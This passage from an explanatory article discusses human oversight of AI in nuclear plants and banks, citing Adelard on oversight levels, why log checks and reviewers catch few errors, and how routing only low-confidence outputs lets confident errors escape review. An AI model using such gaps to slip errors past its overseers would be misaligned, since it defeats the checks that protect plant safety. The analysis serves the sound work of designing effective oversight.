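Adelard uses three levels of oversight, which it attributes to European Union legislation: the AI acts only on request and only on specified tasks, a person approves its key decisions, or a person watches and steps in when necessary. Adelard considers approval of key decisions the most realistic arrangement for nuclear uses and would keep the first level for more critical work or for a trial period. With a highly autonomous system, oversight may amount to reading logs and making periodic checks. Such checks can reveal a pattern of errors, but they can't prevent harm that has already happened, so m is 1 for that harm.

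Several of Adelard's observations are reasons to give reviewers little credit without a test. A wrong output that looks highly plausible may show no symptom. Current AI can't give a meaningful explanation of why it produced an output. Operators can take responsibility for the AI's answer only if they can do the task themselves, by hand or with conventional tools. Adelard also calls for research into what people need to detect AI errors, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to design a review that deserves a fixed credit.

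Adelard also warns against treating an AI's confidence score as a probability or using it in reliability calculations. This matters when an organisation sends only low-confidence outputs to a reviewer. Suppose the AI is confident in 30% of its errors, and the reviewer catches 90% of the rest. The reviewer never sees the confident errors, so m is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and the credit is 2.7 instead of the 10 we would calculate from a test of the reviewer.

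American banks have even less official guidance. Regulators there had long expected banks to validate their models before use and monitor them afterwards. They replaced that guidance in April 2026, and according to Srivastava the new version does not cover generative or agentic AI.

The consultancy Adelard describes a safety argument that doesn't require estimating how reliable the reviewer or the AI is. Engineers can sometimes show that a plant stays safe whatever the AI does, for example because a valve physically can't open beyond a safe flow rate. But Adelard adds that a random number generator would pass the same test, so the operator still has to show that the AI is better than conventional equipment.
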